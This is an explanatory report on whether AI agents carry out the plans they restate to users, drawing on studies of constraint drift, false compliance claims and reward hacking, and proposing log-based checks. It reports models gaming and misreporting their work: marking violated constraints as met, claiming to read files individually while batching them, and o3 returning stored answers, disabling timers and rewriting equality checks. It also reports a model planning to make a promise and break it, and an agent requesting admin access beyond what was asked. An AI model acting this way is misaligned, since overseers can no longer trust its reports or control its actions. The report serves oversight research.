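Some people miss errors because they expect to have been understood, as air traffic controllers do when they miss errors in a pilot's readback. In the study by He and colleagues, people who were more inclined to trust automation or had more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had got the right result. Good performance encourages people to expect that they have been understood. People who tried the in-car assistant told Kirmayr and colleagues that they would want less detail as it proved reliable, but more again for new, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. Adjusting the detail in this way would save time, but the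 assistant would have to identify which requests are ambiguous, and models often fail to do so.

A warning is the closest thing to a tested countermeasure. In half of their trials, Bickmore and colleagues had the assistant add that its information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the warning and 4 of 64 without it. But the warning was the same whether the paraphrase was right or wrong, so it couldn't help anyone tell which paraphrases were wrong. Some participants also expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. No study seems to have tested a way to keep people alert for a rare wrong restatement.

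Fluent wording also hides errors. Siri's garbled sentences were an obvious sign of trouble, but a language model's misreadings come without one. He's group likewise suspects that plausible plans misled its participants. Giving people something concrete to judge is a promising countermeasure, as with the tests that helped programmers in the small TiCoder study. Explanations derived from code may help for a similar reason, because a smooth summary can't hide what the code will do.

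Habitual approval is the cause with the best-tested remedy, at least for dangerous commands. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands the testers had seen, and it blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 that people had approved and allowed only 6 that people had stopped. A check like this can also catch some misreadings. When somebody at the company asked for read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it because the role didn't match the request. But an automated check can use only what the user has written or what is in the files. If the manager never mentioned the audit, "clean up the customer table" could seem to permit deleting 4,100 inactive customers. People might pay more attention to the restatement if they didn't have to approve routine requests, but that too needs testing.

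Some users don't yet know what they want. A manager who has never thought about inactive customers has no settled intent to check the restatement against, and may approve it because nothing in it sounds wrong. A specific paraphrase may prompt some thought. Tsourakis and colleagues suggest that their paraphrases gave people a chance to reconsider an ambiguous question, but their evidence comes from questionnaires and conversations with very few users.

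People also have trouble putting an objection into words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Many of those conversations probably needed no correction. But interviews with 16 regular users suggested that people also held back because they lacked common ground with the model, couldn't verify its answers, or struggled to say what was wrong in enough detail. Sharma's group then added six aids to a chat interface, and 20 people gave better and more frequent feedback with them than with ordinary ChatGPT.

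Those aids help people comment on an answer they have already seen. They don't show that people can work out what they want before seeing a result, and there seems to be no tested way to help people do that. Asking the manager to choose between keeping and deleting the old accounts would at least raise the issue, but a manager with no view may pick either one just to get on with the job. In that case a backup is safer, because the manager can decide after seeing the result.

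## Whether models do what they restated

A model may still delete some customers after the office manager approves a restatement that includes "I will keep every customer." In the main experiment on this problem, models could repeat a user's constraints almost perfectly but still produce work that did not fully follow them.

### A correct restatement and a wrong number

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested seven models on the DriftBench benchmark. Each of its 38 research briefs, drawn from 24 fields, has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. In the main condition, the model proposed a study and the user then pressed for improvements, such as making the idea more novel or adding another component. The model had standing instructions to track the constraints and refuse any change that would break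 one.

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof separately asked the model to reproduce the objective, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. The brief was still in the model's input. Kruthof did not add the model's answers to the conversation, so restating couldn't influence the next proposal.

One brief, for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts measles outbreaks, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used 1,000 from its first proposal onward. When Kruthof asked it for the constraints after the fifth turn, it correctly gave 10,000, but its final proposal still used 1,000 and marked the constraint as met.

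Someone who read only that last restatement would have had no reason to worry. But two of the model's earlier restatements contained the wrong number, so repeated checks might have exposed the error. The model made the mistake before the user applied any pressure, so it looks more like a slip than a concession.

### How often models departed from their constraints

The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Most of the shortfall came from a length limit that cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. When Kruthof repeated the requests with a higher limit, the model's accuracy rose to 100%.

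The knows-but-violates rate is the share of runs in which a model restates its constraints correctly and still breaks or stretches one. A run counted if the model reproduced at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves and a judge found that its final proposal did not fully respect every hard constraint. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the same proposals.

| Model under pressure | Rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge |
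|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges ranked GPT-5.4 first but disagreed widely about how often any model departed from its brief. They scored each proposal from 0 to 4, and only a 4 counted as full compliance. As a judge, GPT-5.4 gave scores about half a point lower than Opus did on average. Because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were a 3 or a 4, even this small difference changes whether many proposals count as fully compliant.

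The judges agreed much more closely on the effect of pressure. For every model, their estimates of how far pressure lowered the score differed by at most 0.18 points. So the evidence is good that pressure makes models depart further from a brief, though the evidence for any particular rate is poor.

Models also fell short of full compliance without pressure. Across all 2,116 scored runs, which covered four conditions, 33.2% of proposals written in response to a single request did not fully comply, compared with 53.2% under pressure. The figure was 31.3% when the user only wrote "Continue." between turns. Requests for something better therefore reduced compliance, while a longer conversation by itself did not, at least over six turns.

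### Stretched constraints and broken ones

Opus, acting as judge, rated most of these departures as mild. It gave 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases a 3, meaning that the model had stretched a constraint or handled it ambiguously. But the measles proposal, whose population limit was wrong by a factor of ten, also scored a 3. When Opus checked the same proposal one constraint at a time, it marked the error as a violation.

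Four people, including Kruthof, rated a sample of proposals without knowing which model had written them or in which condition. They found at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (36.6%) and in 2 of 26 written in response to a single request (7.7%). The samples are small, and the raters differed in strictness. On the same 55 proposals, one marked 31 violations and another 86. Still, on the constraints that both had checked, people found more than twice as many problems as the model judge did, so the problems the judge reported were probably real. Roughly a third is a more useful estimate than the rates in the table of how often a proposal written under pressure breaks a limit outright.

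A smaller test on programming tasks was inconclusive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite restated the constraints correctly but departed from one of them in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, but it also departed from a constraint in 19 of 20 runs without pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 20, too few to show an effect. No programming run contained a clear violation.

The newest models are noticeably more capable than these seven, and the large gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama suggests that training can reduce the problem. The rates also don't measure the chance that a model changes course after an objection, which is the last of the three probabilities in the catch rate. Kruthof put the constraints in the brief from the start, and in the pressure runs nobody told the model that it had broken one.

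### What a word-for-word restatement leaves untested

The label "knows but violates" overstates what the model has been shown to know, because repeating text that is still in the input is very little evidence of understanding. The measles brief also required a measure of vaccine hesitancy from one existing survey, with no composite index. A model could repeat that requirement word for word and still not recognise that the measure it had picked combined several surveys.

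A paraphrase would have been a harder test. If the model had written, "I will use the answers to one question from one survey," a reader could have compared that with the proposal. Some of the departures that Kruthof counted as knowing may therefore have been misreadings that a paraphrase would have exposed. Misreading can't explain the departures from the population limit, because the number 10,000 is hard to misunderstand. Kruthof leaves the cause open. The models may have given too much weight to the user's latest message, or tried too hard to produce something impressive.

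Reasoning about a constraint doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) examined the reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before answering. For rules that required counting or coordinating parts of the answer, how relevant the reasoning was to the rule had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the answer obeyed it. However, a program scored relevance, and its scores don't distinguish good reasoning about a rule from bad. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

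A model can also follow a rule that it can't state. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to leave certain ingredients out of its answers. Training raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the model became worse at listing the constraints when asked. Those rules came from training and not from the request, so the result is weak evidence about a limit the manager has just typed. It does mean that a model that omits a rule from its restatement won't necessarily break it.

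### Reminders and the model's own checklist

A reminder should help if models lose track of the brief. In one of Kruthof's conditions, the user applied the same pressure but had the model go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 and from 98.7% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%) or Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet may have improved more than these figures show, because a length limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among the complete ones, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20.

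Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder, in which a second model checked each proposal and named any constraint it seemed to violate. This brought Flash-Lite down to 50.0% but made no detectable difference to Sonnet, Llama or Qwen3. With only about 38 runs per model, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

Each final proposal was supposed to end with the model's own checklist of whether it had met each constraint. The judges found 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models stretched or violated a constraint. The checklist included that constraint in 229 of those cases. The model marked it as met in 223 of them, sometimes with a hedge, and never marked it as unmet.

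Some of those ticks may have been right. When Kruthof had another model recheck 50 of the 282 cases, it classified 6 as departures and 19 as not, and left the rest undecided. But the models also ticked every constraint that they had listed and satisfied, so a tick appeared whether or not the work complied. By the rule for weighing evidence used earlier for ambiguous restatements, a tick shouldn't change the reader's opinion.

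### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

A reader can compare a proposal with its brief, but it is harder to check whether a model followed an instruction about how to do the work, because the finished product may look the same either way. For example, an auditor who tells a model to open 50 files one at a time may get a report that doesn't show whether it did.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models agreed to do with the software's automatic log of their actions. Six models had to check 50 files and could either read them individually or process them in one batch. With the plainest wording, the models used the batch option in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually in all ten of its sessions but never did.

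That result depends heavily on the wording. Shin gives the plain version of the request as "check these files", and it isn't clear how firmly that version required individual reading. If that is all the user says, processing a batch is hardly disobedience. Most of the models took the shortcut by default but gave it up when told to. When the wording was "do NOT batch read", four of the six complied in 90–100% of sessions, although GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 70B did in only 10%. A single correction also fixed the problem in all 30 sessions in which Shin tried one.

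Rates were very different for other procedures. Models that had to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time. When they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, they followed the sequence only 4% of the time, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards text people like, since people like reasons but never see whether the masking came first. This fits the results, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Shin did not test the explanation by training models with different rewards.

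Shin was the only author, and the models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones. But the finding most useful to a developer, that removing the batch tool raised compliance from zero to 74.7%, doesn't depend much on the models' age. If a manager has approved a plan that deletes nobody, the software can likewise deny the model permission to delete.

### Can text alone reveal a shortcut?

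Shin also makes a much stronger claim, that no person or model, now or in future, can detect the gap from the text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

I(actions; verdict) ≤ I(actions; text)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A reader who sees only the text can't extract more information about the actions than the text contains, but the text may still contain some.

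Suppose 100 sessions end with the sentence "I read each file individually," and it is true in 60 of them. If nothing else distinguishes the true reports from the false ones, a reader does best by believing them all, and is right 60 times. Now suppose 25 of the 40 false reports include the same vague comment about every file, and none of the true ones do. A careful reader can reject those 25 and be right 85 times, but still can't tell the other 15 false reports from the true ones.

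Shin's results look like this second case. Six language models that read only the text sorted sessions into three categories with an average accuracy of 40–53%, and the best reached 60%. Guessing would give about 33%. Nine people did far worse, and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 of the sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Guessing should have got about five of those right, so the text may have misled these readers, or they may have started out too suspicious. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Shin's, which is that text alone is an unreliable guide to what a model did and that most such questions can be settled by checking a log of its actions.

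### Knowing what the user wants and pursuing a score

So far, carelessness or habit could explain most of the departures. Some models have also done things that, when asked, they said went against what the user wanted.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of models on programming and research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote code that found and returned the correct answer already stored by the scoring system, and that disabled the part of the system that measured time. The evaluators then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

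A restatement would probably not have prevented this, since o3 seems to have understood the task. On another task, METR added requests to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. However, the rate of cheating varied widely, from 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks to every run on one task where the model could see how the scoring worked.

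METR's question is more useful than an ordinary restatement, because it made o3 compare a specific plan with the user's intent. An agent's software could ask the model, or a second model, the same question before each risky step. This check would miss some cheating, because on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its cheating matched what the user wanted.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* separately tested five models on adapted versions of METR's test and three other scenarios. It also found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the tendency doesn't simply grow with each new model. But METR later detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard setup.

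One likely cause is training in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that learns to aim for the grader's approval will look just like one that aims to help the user. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

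Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
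|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

How reliably the late version kept its promise depended on what it believed would score well. In one run, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and planned to make the promise and break it. A restatement is a weaker commitment than an explicit promise, so there is no reason to expect such a model to follow it more reliably.

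These were intermediate versions that OpenAI did not release, and the researchers picked that run because it was striking. The growing preference for the grader was clear on some programming tests but weak or uncertain on others. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce a model that keeps or breaks its word depending on the grader, but it doesn't show how often a released model would break a limit that an office manager had confirmed.

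### Comparing the work with the confirmed text

Once the manager has approved a restatement, it can serve as a checklist for the work. Some items can be checked in the finished table, and others need the log of what the model did and when.

Suppose the manager approves this restatement: "I will back up the table before changing anything, put the phone numbers in one format, remove stray spaces, and keep all 12,000 customers as separate records." The model later reports that it has cleaned the table and kept every customer. An item-by-item comparison might look like this.

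| Confirmed item | What to compare | What turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Back up first | Times in the action log | The first change came at 10:02 and the backup at 10:05 |
| One phone format | Every number against the format | 60 foreign numbers don't fit |
| No stray spaces | A search of the text columns | None left |
| All 12,000 customers, as separate records | Customer numbers before and after | Three are missing, because the model merged them at 10:20 |

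The model's report was wrong about the customers and didn't mention the backup. The finished table would have shown that customers were merged, but only the log shows that the backup was late. Since the merges came after the backup, the manager can restore all three accounts. The foreign numbers are the kind of stretched constraint that Kruthof's judges disagreed about, and the manager has to decide whether they matter.

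Checking off the items would miss a change that none of them covers, such as a rewritten email address. The software should also list every other difference between the old and new tables.

Programs can do much of this work, but not all. Kruthof found that 104 of the 234 hard constraints in the research briefs contained a number that a program could test, though for some of these it could test only part of the constraint. A reader has to check the rest. A second model can help, but it should receive the confirmed text, the result and the log without the first model's summary. Kruthof similarly removed the models' closing checklists before showing proposals to the human raters. In the database tests described earlier, a checking model also did much better when it couldn't see the assistant's messages.

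If the manager can't undo a change, the comparison has to happen before the change takes effect. The model can edit a copy of the table, and the software can replace the original only after the copy passes.

The model must not be able to alter the check. In another of METR's examples, o3 rewrote the command that tests whether two values are equal, so that its answers always counted as correct. If the office manager's model can edit the comparison program or the log, a result showing no discrepancies proves very little, so both should be kept where the model can't change them.
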